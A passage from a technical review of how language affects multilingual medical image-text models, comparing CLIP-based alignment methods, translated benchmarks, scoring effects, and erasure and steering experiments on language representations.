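| ToMCLIP | 1% of these | 80.8 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

Almost all of the improvement over CLIP came from matching translations, and ToMCLIP's extra losses added about one point. When trained on 1% of the data, around 20,000 captions, MCLIP became much worse than CLIP in English and slightly worse even in Spanish, which CLIP had not specifically learned. The same could happen in medicine, where translated text is scarce. A developer could avoid the drop in English by continuing to use the original encoder for English prompts.

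*uCLIP* (Chung, Shin and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for translated captions during this stage. It kept CLIP and a multilingual text encoder fixed and trained only two small projection networks, with 1.7 million trainable parameters in total, compared with at least 375 million in the rival models tested. English links the two text encoders because both can process it.

For each English sentence, uCLIP computes two embeddings, one from each encoder. It uses CLIP's to search a store of images and the multilingual encoder's to search a store of texts in other languages. In each store, it takes an average of the embeddings, giving the most weight to those most similar to the sentence. For the images, the average is

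$$\bar v=\sum_k w_k v_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{\exp(\langle e,v_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\langle e,v_j\rangle/\tau)},$$

where $e$ is CLIP's embedding of the English sentence and $v_k$ is the embedding of image $k$. A contrastive loss then pulls the image average towards the text average, and the two embeddings of the English sentence towards each other. Chung and colleagues also add random noise to the embeddings so that the projections learn to match neighbourhoods and not just exact points.

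uCLIP was tested on everyday images with captions in Czech, Finnish, Croatian, Hungarian and Romanian. On the XM3600 dataset, uCLIP ranked a correct caption in its top ten for 71.8% of images, compared with 64.3% for MCLIP. MCLIP was better at finding an image from its caption, with 77.5% against 70.4%. The main comparisons do not include English, so they don't measure how large a language gap remained.

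uCLIP also depends heavily on its multilingual encoder. On another collection, its success rate in finding captions was 32.2% with multilingual-e5-base, from the family that strongly favours the query's language in searches, and 53.2% with MPNet, whose developers had already trained it to place translated sentences close together. So although uCLIP needs no translations of its own, its best results probably benefit from those used to train MPNet.

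Medical reports would be a harder test. If the multilingual encoder places "effusion" close to "no effusion", as text encoders often do with opposites, the average would mix reports that find an effusion with reports that rule one out. Captions of everyday photographs rarely mention what is missing, so we can learn little about this problem from Chung and colleagues' results.

uCLIP is about 20 times faster than translating each query and passing it to CLIP, taking 24 milliseconds instead of 480. That would matter for a busy image search, but a hospital using a fixed list of diseases could translate it once. Wang and colleagues avoid training altogether by steering a generative model's internal activations towards those for English, with gains of up to 6.33%.

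### Changing the mismatched pairs

Luo and colleagues' method, Meta-CLIP, gives extra weight to mismatched pairs from similar scanners, so that recognising the scanner helps the model less. They calculate a similarity $K$ between 0 and 1 for every two images in a batch, based on the make of the scanner and settings such as exposure time. They then increase the similarity score of a mismatched pair by up to 0.25, in proportion to $K$.

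At their temperature of 0.1, this multiplies the weight of a pair with identical settings by $\exp(0.25/0.1)\approx12$, relative to a pair with no settings in common.

Luo and colleagues did not apply this to language, but it could shrink the 0.68 nats that a model gains from matching images to reports by language alone. If mismatched reports in the same language counted 12 times as much, the gain would be about 0.08. Training would then push the model far less toward grouping reports by language, although nothing in the loss would bring translations together. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a similar limit with scanners, because it does not explicitly align patients with the same disease across machines.

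The X-ray version, trained on Boston data alone, reached an average AUC of 86.0% on PadChest, compared with 80.9% for KAD, the model it is based on. Performance on X-rays from Alicante can therefore improve considerably without any Spanish in the training data, though other differences between the models may account for some of the gain.

The choice of settings matters because some also help predict disease. For CT scans, Luo and colleagues used seven settings, which together predicted diseases with an AUC of 59%. Using all 43 available settings raised this to 72%, so weighting by all of them could teach the model to ignore signs of disease along with signs of the scanner. Weighting by language would carry the same risk if one hospital's patients were sicker.

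### What each method needs and measured

Only ToMCLIP's evaluation covers both language clustering and the language gap, and it used everyday images and text.

| Method | What it needs | Language clustering | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-only training (Englebert and colleagues) | Many reports from one hospital | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Translated reports (Wald and colleagues; Bouaziz and colleagues) | A reliable medical translator | Not measured | Not measured |
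| Structured findings (Chu and colleagues) | A model that rewrites reports, extended to each language | Not measured | Not measured |
| Extracted labels (*MOSAIC*) | A language model and some reports labelled by experts | Not measured | Measured on the same reports in English and Spanish, without images |
| ToMCLIP (You and colleagues) | A working English model and translated captions | Plotted for English and Korean | Measured in 13 languages |
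| uCLIP (Chung and colleagues) | A working English model, a good multilingual encoder and unpaired images and texts | Not measured | No English score in the main comparisons |
| Meta-CLIP (Luo and colleagues) | Scanner records for the training images | Measured by dataset, not language | Not measured |

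## Tests that ask the same question in different languages

When a tester keeps the image and translates only the question, the patient, scanner and hospital stay the same, so differences between hospitals can't explain a gap in results between languages. Wan and colleagues did this when they gave Med-UniC English and Spanish prompts. Most later tests use models that generate text answers, such as MedGemma.

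A weakness of this design is that one version of the question is usually a translation of the other. A model may do worse on the translation because it is weak in that language, because the wording is unclear or wrong, or because the marking doesn't recognise a correct answer.

The design also assumes that the right answer is the same in every language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) traces this assumption through earlier research, much of which counts any departure from the English answer as a failure. The assumption is safe for a question such as "Is there fluid around the left lung?" but less so for questions about treatment, because national guidelines differ. One such question, in the eight-language test described next, asks which antibiotic to give a three-year-old with pneumonia.

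### One set of images in eight languages

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published a test of 2,071 questions from public collections, each in eight languages. Some questions cover whether a finding is present, its attributes (such as side, size or severity), or how a patient's X-rays have changed over time. Others require the model to combine an image with a written case history. All are yes/no or multiple-choice, so marking is equally strict in every language.

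Google Translate produced the first drafts, and GPT-5.4 then corrected the medical terms. In a subset of the questions, the share of drafts that GPT-5.4 changed ranged from 36% for Spanish questions about whether a finding is present to 84% for Japanese questions about attributes. Research group members trained in medicine or linguistics then checked every item. Some of the changes may have been stylistic, but the rates suggest that a test built on unedited machine translation would contain many doubtful questions.

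Arabic scored lowest of the eight languages, 5.50 points below English, but this gap is an average over five models that differ widely. The first three models in the table are open, meaning anyone can download them, and the last two are closed.

| Model | English | Arabic | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.3 | 48.0 | 46.5 (Bulgarian) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 70.2 | 64.5 | 64.5 (Arabic) |
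| InternVL3.5 14B | 62.2 | 49.7 | 49.7 (Arabic) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.6 | 70.2 | 67.7 (French) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 80.3 | 78.7 | 77.2 (French) |

Arabic came last because of the open models, and InternVL3.5 alone accounts for almost half of the average gap between English and Arabic. For the two closed models, Arabic ranked third of the eight languages, after English and Spanish. Gemini did slightly better in Spanish (80.6%) than in English. When Wang and colleagues averaged the models in each group, the largest gap between English and another language was 8.17 points for the open models and 3.51 points for the closed ones.

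Among the seven languages other than English, the amount of training data made little difference. Chinese, Spanish, French and Japanese, which have more, averaged only 1.01 points above Thai, Arabic and Bulgarian, which have less. English scored 4.3 points above the average of the seven, a larger gap. English has the most training data, but it was also the only language that did not go through Google Translate for this test. Either could explain the gap, and the scores alone can't show which does.

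The French results suggest that translation affected the scores. On the questions about attributes, all five models scored 3 to 14 points lower in French than in English, and French had the lowest average of any language. The models were almost certainly trained on far more French than Bulgarian or Thai, so a general weakness in French is an unlikely cause. A few badly worded French questions could have lowered all five models' scores.

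Wang and colleagues conclude that language matters more for some tasks than for others. The spread between the best and worst language was 8.14 points for questions about attributes and 5.68 for questions about the presence of a finding. However, they used half of the questions to develop a steering method, which left 118 questions about attributes and 366 about presence for calculating the scores. Each question about attributes is worth 0.85 points. Random error also widens the spread between the best and worst of eight scores, so the smaller set would tend to show a wider spread even if every language were equally difficult.

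The evidence is firmer for questions that combine an image with a case history. They had a spread of 8.10 points on 284 questions, and they contain the most text for a model to misread. A difficult task doesn't necessarily have a large language gap. Questions about changes over time had the lowest average accuracy, at 55.80%, but also the smallest spread, at 5.15 points.

### Right answers that count as wrong

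When models answer in their own words, the scoring method can create most of the accuracy gap between languages. In June 2026, Yudhistira and colleagues published IndoRad-VQA, an Indonesian version of 2,248 questions about 315 radiology images. They tested seven open models in English and Indonesian. At first they accepted only answers that matched the reference exactly, and average accuracy was 45.09% in English and 19.82% in Indonesian, a gap of 25.27 points.

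Under that rule, a model that answered "right" when the reference said *kanan*, the Indonesian word for the right side, got no credit. Yudhistira and colleagues added a list of equivalent answers, which treats "lung", *paru* and *paru-paru* as the same. The Indonesian score rose to 37.18%, while the English score hardly changed. The gap shrank to 8.07 points, so about two thirds of the original gap had come from the marking.

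The marking rule also changed the models' ranking. MedGemma scored highest in Indonesian under both rules, but InternVL3-2B was a close second, at 25.40%, when only exact matches counted. It came last, at 29.77%, when equivalent answers were accepted, because the other models had given many more correct answers that didn't match the expected wording.

Even the 8.07-point gap may be an overestimate. The synonym list covers only 14 groups of words, so correct synonyms outside it still count as wrong. A small translation model with 4 billion parameters translated the questions and reference answers, and no radiologist checked the translations. If it mistranslated a reference answer, a correct answer would be marked wrong.

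Yudhistira and colleagues tried to classify the models' mistakes. They list 7,990 answers as correct in English but wrong in Indonesian. That label can't be right, because the seven models gave only about 7,200 correct answers in English altogether. They also put 83% of the errors into one category for "other" mistakes of terminology or vision, so readers learn little about what caused them.

They conclude that medical training does not make a model robust to a change of language. It did not close the gap, but with equivalent answers accepted, the two medical models lost less in Indonesian (6.6 and 6.8 points) than the two general-purpose models (10.8 and 11.2). Gemma-SEA-LION, a model adapted to Southeast Asian languages, lost only 3.5. The medical model MedGemma still had the best Indonesian score, 44.4% against 36.9% for Gemma-SEA-LION, so a doctor working in Indonesian would do better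 with MedGemma despite its larger gap.

### When English is the translation

Both of those studies started mainly from English text. By contrast, *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RadM-Bench, a test with 360 teaching cases in English and 360 ordinary cases from a Chinese hospital. Models propose five diagnoses for each case, and radiologists score the list from 0 to 3, giving less credit when the correct diagnosis appears lower down.

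With images included, OpenAI's o3 scored 1.14 on the English cases and 0.79 on the Chinese ones. These scores don't isolate the effect of language, because the two sets contained very different cases. Rare diseases made up 46% of the English set and 9% of the Chinese set, and the English cases had been on a public website, so the models may have been trained on them.

Wu and colleagues translated the 360 Chinese case histories into English with the language model DeepSeek-V3 and retested the models to separate the effect of language from that of content. All ten models scored lower in English, and the drop was statistically significant for nine. The score of o3 fell from 0.59 to 0.40. The experiment apparently used only the text, since 0.59 is also o3's score on the Chinese cases without images.

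In all three studies, models tended to do worse on the translated version. English scores were higher than those for the seven translations in the eight-language test and for Indonesian in IndoRad-VQA, but lower than Chinese scores when the Chinese text was the original.

Simple arithmetic shows how translation and language can combine. Suppose a model is $a$ points more accurate in English than in another language when both texts are equally good, and that translating a question in either direction costs $t$ points. The original then beats the translation by

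$$D_{\text{from English}}=t+a,\qquad D_{\text{into English}}=t-a.$$

If a test that starts from English finds a difference of 8 points and a test that starts from the other language finds 2, then $t=5$ and $a=3$. The first test alone would overstate the other language's disadvantage, and the second alone would make English look like the harder language. None of the studies described here ran both tests on the same models.

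Wu and colleagues' result shows only that translation lowered the score by more than any penalty for Chinese input, although they say it rules out such a penalty. If translating the histories lowered o3's score by 0.25 points and using Chinese lowered it by 0.06, the score would still have dropped by 0.19 after translation. They do acknowledge that the translation may have lost information and that the comparison is not a clean test of language.

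Some of the losses are surprisingly large for a translation problem. MedGemma-4B, which had extra training on medical English, lost 0.19 points. Judging by its other scores, it started at only about 0.28 to 0.36, so it lost more than half. The set-up may have contributed. Wu and colleagues kept the same prompt template, and if its instructions stayed in Chinese, the models had to work with two languages at once. The radiologists did not know which model had produced an answer, but they could see the language of the case history.

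### Strong and weak models respond differently

Professional translation makes the results easier to interpret, though it doesn't remove the problem. *WorldMedQA-V* (Matos, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 568 questions with images from medical exams in Brazil, Israel, Japan and Spain. Native-speaking doctors checked the English translations. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of four models from OpenAI and Google and of six open models, all from 2024 or earlier.

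| Original language | Questions | OpenAI and Google models: original / English | Open models: original / English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 89 | 65 / 61 | 39 / 43 |
| Hebrew | 186 | 43 / 50 | 28 / 35 |
| Japanese | 168 | 75 / 64 | 45 / 48 |
| Spanish | 125 | 64 / 66 | 39 / 52 |

The open models did better in English every time, even though the English questions were translations. Their weakness in the original languages evidently lowered their scores more than the translation did. The OpenAI and Google models did better in the original Portuguese and Japanese than in English, about equally well in Spanish, and worse in Hebrew. GPT-4o, the best of them, scored 88.1% in Japanese and 72.0% in English.

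Poor translation may be only part of the reason for that 16-point difference. The Japanese exams were on a government website, so GPT-4o could have been trained on some of the questions and recalled them more easily in the original wording. Matos and colleagues also did not translate text inside the images, so an English question could come with an image labelled in Japanese. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the RadM-Bench results, because the Chinese cases came from a private hospital database.

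These exam questions probably reappear in the eight-language test. Wang and colleagues list WorldMedQA-V as a source, and their set of questions combining images with case histories has 568 items, the same number as WorldMedQA-V. If the sets are the same, the English text was a translation, and the Japanese exam questions had been translated into English and then back into Japanese. On that set, the five models averaged 68.10% in English and 61.83% in Japanese. Using the original Japanese questions might have narrowed this gap or reversed it, as it did for GPT-4o.

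### Averages can hide changed answers

In *PerMed-MM*, Khoramfar, Dousti and Faili (2025) looked at individual answers as well as averages. They used Google Translate to translate 733 Persian questions with images from Iranian medical board exams into six languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 62% in Persian and lower in all six translations, including 60% in English and 56% in Arabic, its lowest score. Two weaker models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, scored 3 and 2 points higher in English than in Persian, which fits the pattern in the exams from the other four countries.

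Gemini answered 116 questions (15.8%) correctly in only one of the two languages, 64 in Persian and 52 in English, which accounts for its 2-point difference. If each of the 116 were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 31% of the time. The 2-point difference is therefore weak evidence that Gemini was better in Persian, although the choice of language might have changed the verdict for about one patient in six.

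When Khoramfar and colleagues had the stronger model Gemini 2.5 Pro redo the translations, the number of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right only in Persian fell from 64 to 56. Better translation helped, but most of these failures remained. The researchers see this as a sign that machine translation is too unpredictable to rely on in medicine.

That argument lacks a comparison with questions reworded in the same language, which also sometimes changes models' answers. If rewording the Persian questions had also changed the outcome on 100 of them, the problem would be sensitivity to wording in general. Researchers could also translate the questions into English and back into Persian. Any drop from the original Persian score would then measure the damage done by translation, because the language would be the same.

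The number of changed answers also gives a rough estimate of how many questions a test needs. If a model's result changes on about 16% of questions, the standard error of the gap is about $\sqrt{0.16/n}$ for $n$ questions. That is 1.5 points for the 733 Iranian questions and, in the eight-language test, 2.1 for the 366 questions about whether a finding is present and 3.7 for the 118 about attributes. A single model would need a gap of more than 7 points on those 118 questions for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

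### Separate questions in English and Chinese

Some bilingual tests ask different questions in each language. For example, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on 138 English and 160 Chinese radiology questions. The researchers tested four of the models between December 2025 and January 2026, and Llama 4 Maverick in September 2026.

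| Model | English questions | Chinese questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 86.9 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.9 | 68.1 | 21.8 |
| Doubao | 81.2 | 76.9 | 4.3 |
| Yuanbao | 79.0 | 66.9 | 12.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0 | 66.9 | 12.1 |

The Chinese questions came from exams for senior medical staff, and most of the English ones came from a journal's picture quiz and a radiology website. The Chinese set could be harder, so these differences are not language gaps in the sense used so far.

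Difficulty alone would not easily explain why GPT-5.2 lost 21.8 points while Doubao, a Chinese company's model, lost only 4.3. Liu and colleagues suggest that models do better in English because high-quality medical text online is mostly English. But they found some of the public questions online almost word for word, so a model could have learned the answers to the English quiz. Translating both sets and testing all five models again would show whether GPT-5.2 has trouble with Chinese or with those particular questions.

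### Results from newer models

The latest models have closed much of the gap on written medical questions. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (October 2026) covers four models on the medical part of MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. The table gives the share of correct answers for two of them.

| Language | GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Clef-flash |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.99 |
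| Arabic | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Japanese | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Swahili | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Yoruba | 0.91 | 0.79 |

GPT-6 Luna Decisions did as well in Arabic and Hindi as in English, but lost 7 points in Yoruba. Clef-flash matched it in English but lost 20 points in Yoruba. A hospital that compared only their English scores would miss this difference. The English scores are also so close to perfect that a harder test might reveal gaps in other languages too. The questions have no images, so they don't test whether language affects how a model uses a scan.

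*MInfoVisQA* (November 2026) asks questions about non-medical images that contain a lot of information, including text. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 both averaged about 80.4% across languages, but the gap between their best and worst languages was 7.8 points for Gemini and 20.3 for Kimi. In Telugu, Gemini scored 77.3% and Kimi 64.1%. In these tests, the text in the image changed language along with the question and answer.

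A second part of the test kept the questions and answers in English and changed only the language of the text in the image. Accuracy fell for all 25 models, by about 1.5 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 4.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 13.0 for one of the Qwen3.5 models. The same problem could occur in medicine when a scan has written labels or a photograph shows a printed test result, and translating the question would not solve it.

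The paired medical tests with images do not yet include models as recent as these. The newest models in the eight-language test are GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5 9B, both from 2026. IndoRad-VQA used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and RadM-Bench used systems such as GPT-4o and o3. The language gaps in these tests were measured on models available at the time, or on smaller ones that a hospital could run itself, and may not apply to today's best models.

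### Does the gap come from seeing or from reading?

A model can answer many medical exam questions without making much use of the image. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.6 on 286 questions from Polish specialist exams, then removed the image, the question or both. They classified only 15 of the questions as answerable without the image, yet the models got more useful information from the question's text than from the image and did better than chance even when given only the answer choices.

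Pokrywka and colleagues tested only Polish, so they did not measure a language gap, but their result affects how to interpret one. If a model relies mainly on the text, changing the language changes the input it uses most. A lower score in Arabic than in another language could then mean that the model misinterpreted the case history, even if it interpreted the X-ray equally well in both.

Researchers can check whether a gap between languages comes from the text or the images by repeating the test without images. Matos and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on the Japanese exam. Without images, the model scored 85.7% in Japanese and 69.0% in English, a difference of 16.7 points. With images, the difference was 16.1 points, so whatever made the English version harder was almost entirely in the text.

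On the Hebrew exam, GPT-4o scored 58.4% in Hebrew and 58.9% in English without images. Adding the images raised the English score to 63.2% but slightly lowered the Hebrew score, to 57.8%. One might expect this pattern if Hebrew text made it harder for the model to use an image. However, the gap between the images' effects in the two languages amounts to only about nine of the 186 questions, and the same model shows no such effect in Japanese, so confirming it would require a larger test.

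### A gap is not evidence of clustering

All of these tests used models that generate answers, not dual encoders like Med-UniC, so the gaps they found don't show whether a model's embeddings clustered by language.

A model can also separate languages internally without doing worse in them. Wang and colleagues plotted the internal activations of Qwen3.5 9B on questions about whether a finding was present. The eight languages formed clearly separate clusters, with English on one side and the other seven on the opposite side. Yet the model's average accuracy on this type of question was 75.96% in both English and Spanish. It was 75.41% in Thai and 71.31% in Japanese.

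## Tests that alter the language component inside a model

A model can represent languages separately without being less accurate in any of them, so finding language clusters doesn't show that they cause errors. A stronger test is to change the part of the model's internal representation that encodes the language and check whether accuracy changes.

### Erasing the language from finished embeddings

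Han and colleagues used this approach to find out why retrieval works much worse in languages such as Swahili. They tested two general-purpose dual encoders, MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, on 1,000 everyday photographs with captions in 11 languages. For each photograph, the encoder had to rank the right caption first.

They erased the language with LEACE, which changes embeddings as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from identifying the language better than by guessing. A linear classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It could use any difference between the average English and Spanish embeddings to identify the language, so LEACE makes the averages equal. In the earlier toy example, LEACE would set the first number, which records the language, to zero and leave the second unchanged.

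LEACE applies the same transformation to every text, so it also removes any other information in the directions it deletes. Han and colleagues fitted it to 13 languages, whose averages can differ in at most 12 directions. As a control, they removed 12 random directions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the right caption came first.

| Embeddings | MetaCLIP-2, six well-resourced languages | MetaCLIP-2, five low-resource languages | SigLIP-2, six well-resourced languages | SigLIP-2, five low-resource languages |
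|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.1 | 44.1 | 63.3 | 21.7 |
| Language erased | 77.5 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 21.6 |
| Random directions removed | 78.2 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 21.8 |

After the erasure, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the language fell from more than 99% to between 3% and 5%. Retrieval hardly changed. Removing up to 128 language-related directions with another method also made little difference.

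Han and colleagues conclude that the language information is a symptom of the problem, not its cause. But a constant language offset is unlikely to do much harm in their task. They scored each language separately, apparently with all the candidate captions in that language. Every candidate then has roughly the same offset, which cancels as it does with a pair of prompts. The result therefore supports the argument that clustering by language need not change a diagnosis.

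The offset doesn't cancel in searches from caption to photograph. Adding an offset $d$ to the caption changes its dot product with photograph $v$ by $v\cdot d$, which can be larger for some photographs than for others. Han and colleagues report the erasure test only for searches from photograph to caption. The offset also doesn't cancel when the candidates are in several languages, which is why Jang and colleagues could improve multilingual text search by subtracting each language's mean.

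LEACE also leaves any information that only a non-linear classifier can use. Han and colleagues trained a small neural network to remove that too, but it failed. On MetaCLIP-2, a new classifier still identified the language 97.5% of the time, while retrieval in the low-resource languages fell from 44.1% to 27.3%. The network had damaged the embeddings without erasing the language information, so the drop is weak evidence about whether retrieval depends on that information.

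### Averaging and crowding

The erasure test helps explain why averaging a caption's embeddings across six well-resourced languages improved retrieval so much. If the gain came from cancelling the language components, LEACE should have produced a similar one. Averaging also worked for the five low-resource languages, raising MetaCLIP-2's score from 44.1% to 77.8%, compared with 69.4% for English alone.

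One likely reason is that the captions contain different information. People wrote them separately in each language, so one caption may mention the car and another the street. In a second collection, translators put the same captions into each language, and averaging the six well-resourced languages raised MetaCLIP-2's score by 5.6 points instead of 17.2. But extra detail can't be the only reason, because SigLIP-2 still gained 22.5 points on the translated captions. SigLIP-2 was very weak in German, so combining German with five better languages would help even if every caption contained the same information.

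Han and colleagues also found that caption embeddings in some languages lie close together. They averaged 1 minus the cosine similarity over pairs of different captions in the same language, so a lower number means that the embeddings point in more similar directions. In MetaCLIP-2, the average was 0.71 for German, 0.58 for English, 0.43 for Filipino and 0.38 for Swahili.

Across the 11 languages, the correlation between this measure and the retrieval score is about 0.87, but Swahili and Filipino account for much of it. Bengali captions (0.65) were more spread out than English ones, but retrieval was slightly worse for Bengali.

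Crowding doesn't necessarily change which caption ranks first. If every Swahili caption embedding moved halfway towards the Swahili average, the differences between their dot products with a photograph's embedding would halve, but their order would stay the same. Retrieval suffers when the encoder fails to distinguish meanings, and crowding may be a sign of that failure. LEACE wouldn't correct the failure, because making the languages' averages coincide doesn't restore distinctions between captions within a language.

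Smaller differences in similarity could affect a diagnosis even if the order stayed the same. At a temperature of 0.07, an image that is 0.10 more similar to the positive prompt than to the negative one gets a disease probability of 81%. If crowding halved the difference to 0.05, the probability would fall to 67%, and a clinic that followed up everyone above 75% would miss this patient.

### Repairing a caption before the encoder finishes

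Han and colleagues next changed the captions' representations inside the text encoder. MetaCLIP-2 processes a caption in 24 blocks and gathers its meaning in a final token. Three blocks before the output, the researchers replaced that token's numbers with those from the English caption of the same photograph. Swahili retrieval rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, almost the same as English.

When Han and colleagues took the replacement numbers from the English caption of a random photograph, average accuracy in the low-resource languages dropped from 44.1% to 7.7%, so making the token look English was not enough. The replacement didn't have to be English, since French numbers raised accuracy in Swahili to 78.7%. An average over six languages raised it to 88.0%.

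These gains are not very surprising, because the final token at this late stage already contains most of the information the encoder has extracted from the caption. The replacement therefore supplies a nearly finished representation of the English caption. The test shows that the last three blocks can still produce a good embedding and that most of the trouble with Swahili arises before them, but not that the encoder captured the meaning of the Swahili caption. Making the same replacement near the start raised the low-resource average only to 45.5%, probably because the token did not yet contain much of the caption's meaning.

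Retraining the first few blocks on translated captions was a more practical repair. It took about five hours on one processor and needed no images. The average for low-resource languages rose from 44.1% to 53.7% in MetaCLIP-2 and from 21.7% to 38.8% in SigLIP-2, and the well-resourced languages also improved slightly.

The translations had to include the languages that needed help. In a smaller test, retraining SigLIP-2 only on the six well-resourced languages lowered its score in the others from 38.1% to 16%. A hospital that wanted to improve a model's performance in Swahili would therefore probably need Swahili medical text and couldn't rely on better alignment between English and Spanish.

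### One word and many parts of an image

Changing the language can also change where a model finds something in an image. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà, 2026) kept the image encoder fixed and changed only the language of the text. The study used 210 driving photographs and 11 words, such as "pedestrian", in 13 languages. It made a heat map of each word's similarity to every part of a photograph, then compared the highlighted area with the one for the English word. The overlap is 1 if the two areas are identical and 0 if they have no part in common.

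The average overlap was 0.61 in both models for nine well-resourced languages. For Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish, it was 0.50 in the smaller model and 0.46 in the larger one. The highest similarity in the photograph stayed close to the English value, so the models responded about as strongly as in English, but often to different parts of the image.

de Curtò and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the text encoder. That follows from the design of a dual encoder, in which the text can't alter the image embeddings. The study also measures agreement with English and not accuracy. If the English map highlighted a lamp post as a pedestrian, a language that made the same mistake would get a perfect score.

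Still, a language offset could do harm in this task. The model compares one text with many parts of an image, and the offset may raise the text's similarity to some parts more than others. de Curtò and colleagues didn't try removing the offset, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement it causes. With a Spanish prompt, a medical model could give the right diagnosis but highlight the wrong part of the lung.

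A high similarity score would not reveal such a mistake. The researchers suggest entering the same prompt in two languages and rejecting the result if the maps disagree.

### Steering a medical model towards English

Wang and colleagues developed a steering method called MedVL-XLRepE with half of their medical questions and tested it on three open models with the other half. The method adds a vector to a generative model's internal activations. Calculating the vector requires the same questions in both English and the other language.

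Each question has an English and a Bulgarian version, both about the same image. At a chosen middle layer, $h_{en}$ and $h_{bg}$ are the activations for the last token of each version. The language vector $v_{lang}$ is the average of $h_{en}-h_{bg}$ over all questions of one type, such as those about whether a finding is present.

Wang and colleagues also calculate this average for smaller groups of questions. They group the questions by body part and then, separately, by another medical feature, such as the disease in question. For a new Bulgarian question, the method picks the most similar group from each set. The two groups' average differences are the medical vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$. The method then changes the question's activations $h$ to $h'$:

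$$v=v_{lang}+\tfrac12(v_1+v_2),\qquad h'=\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h+\lambda v}{\lVert h+\lambda v\rVert}.$$

The strength $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the fraction keeps the activations at their original length.

Accuracy rose by an average of 2.38 points across 84 combinations of model, question type and language. It rose in 80 of them and stayed the same in the other four. Before steering, the three models averaged 62.2% in English and 56.5% in the other seven languages, so the method closed about two fifths of the gap.

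In Qwen3.5 9B, steering also brought the centres of the other languages' clusters an average of 19.3% closer to English on questions about whether a finding was present. The formula makes a figure like this almost inevitable, because the medical vectors are averages of differences between English and Bulgarian, which makes $v$, on average, about twice $v_{lang}$. Adding a tenth of $v$ therefore moves the Bulgarian centre about 20% of the way to English, whether or not this helps the model answer.

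The same double counting makes it hard to tell whether the medical vectors add anything. On these questions, Qwen gained 0.86 points with the language vector alone, 1.25 with the medical vectors alone and 2.34 with both. Wang and colleagues argue that the language and medical vectors reinforce each other, citing an even larger combined gain on questions about a finding's attributes. But using both also moves the activations about twice as far. They would need to compare the full method with the language vector alone at double strength.

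Many individual gains are small. In nine of the 21 comparisons on the 118 attribute questions, the gain was at most two correct answers, or about 1.7 percentage points.

Chance is unlikely to explain 80 increases and no decreases. However, the 84 comparisons reuse the same questions across languages and models, so they are less independent than the researchers' significance tests assume. Wang and colleagues also appear to have chosen the strength using questions from the test half, so the gains could be smaller on new questions.

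After steering, 16 of the 84 scores were higher than the same model's English score, compared with two before steering. If steering only removed a language handicap, the English score should be roughly the upper limit. The largest gain was for Qwen in Bulgarian, on questions that combine an image with a case history. Accuracy rose from 62.68% to 69.01%, compared with 64.79% in English. That lead of 12 answers out of 284 could be chance, but the number of scores above English suggests that steering may also help in some other way.

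The vector acts on the last token before the model answers. If the model outputs "no" too often in Bulgarian, for example, the vector could correct that bias without improving the model's understanding of the question or the image.

Wang and colleagues do not report adding a random vector of the same length, which would be a useful control similar to Han and colleagues' removal of random directions. They also do not report a second useful control, adding the Bulgarian vector to English questions. If English scores rose too, the vector would be doing more than correcting a language difference.

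Their test of different strengths also suggests that distance from English doesn't fully explain the errors. In Bulgarian, Japanese and Chinese, Qwen's accuracy peaked at a strength of 0.1, which moves the activations about a fifth of the way to English. Moving them further made the results worse, but it should have helped if distance were the only cause.

### Information a model has but may not use

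Research on race and sex in X-ray models addresses the same question. A common test is to freeze a disease model and train a new output layer to predict the patient's race from the model's internal features. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) argues that accurate predictions of race don't prove that the model uses race to diagnose disease.

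A new output layer may be able to predict race from a model's features even if the disease layer doesn't use race. Suppose a model has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and diagnoses disease from $x_1+x_2$. A researcher might still be able to predict race from $x_1-x_2$. Both tasks use the same features, but the sum and the difference are uncorrelated if the features vary independently and by the same amount. If the new layer can't predict race, however, the disease layer can't be using it. Glocker and colleagues compare this test to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but may raise any number of false alarms.

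In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed information about a patient characteristic, such as sex, from six models' embeddings of 230,697 Boston X-rays. They subtracted the part of each embedding that a linear formula could predict from the characteristic, then trained new classifiers for ten findings. The table gives averages over the six models.

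| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it | Loss of AUC on the findings after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 94.2% | less than 0.1 points |
| Race (Black or white) | 83% | 0.15 points |
| Heart failure | 77.4% | 1.8 points |

Sex was the easiest to predict but made almost no difference to the diagnoses. Heart failure affected them more because it often occurs with findings such as fluid in the lungs.

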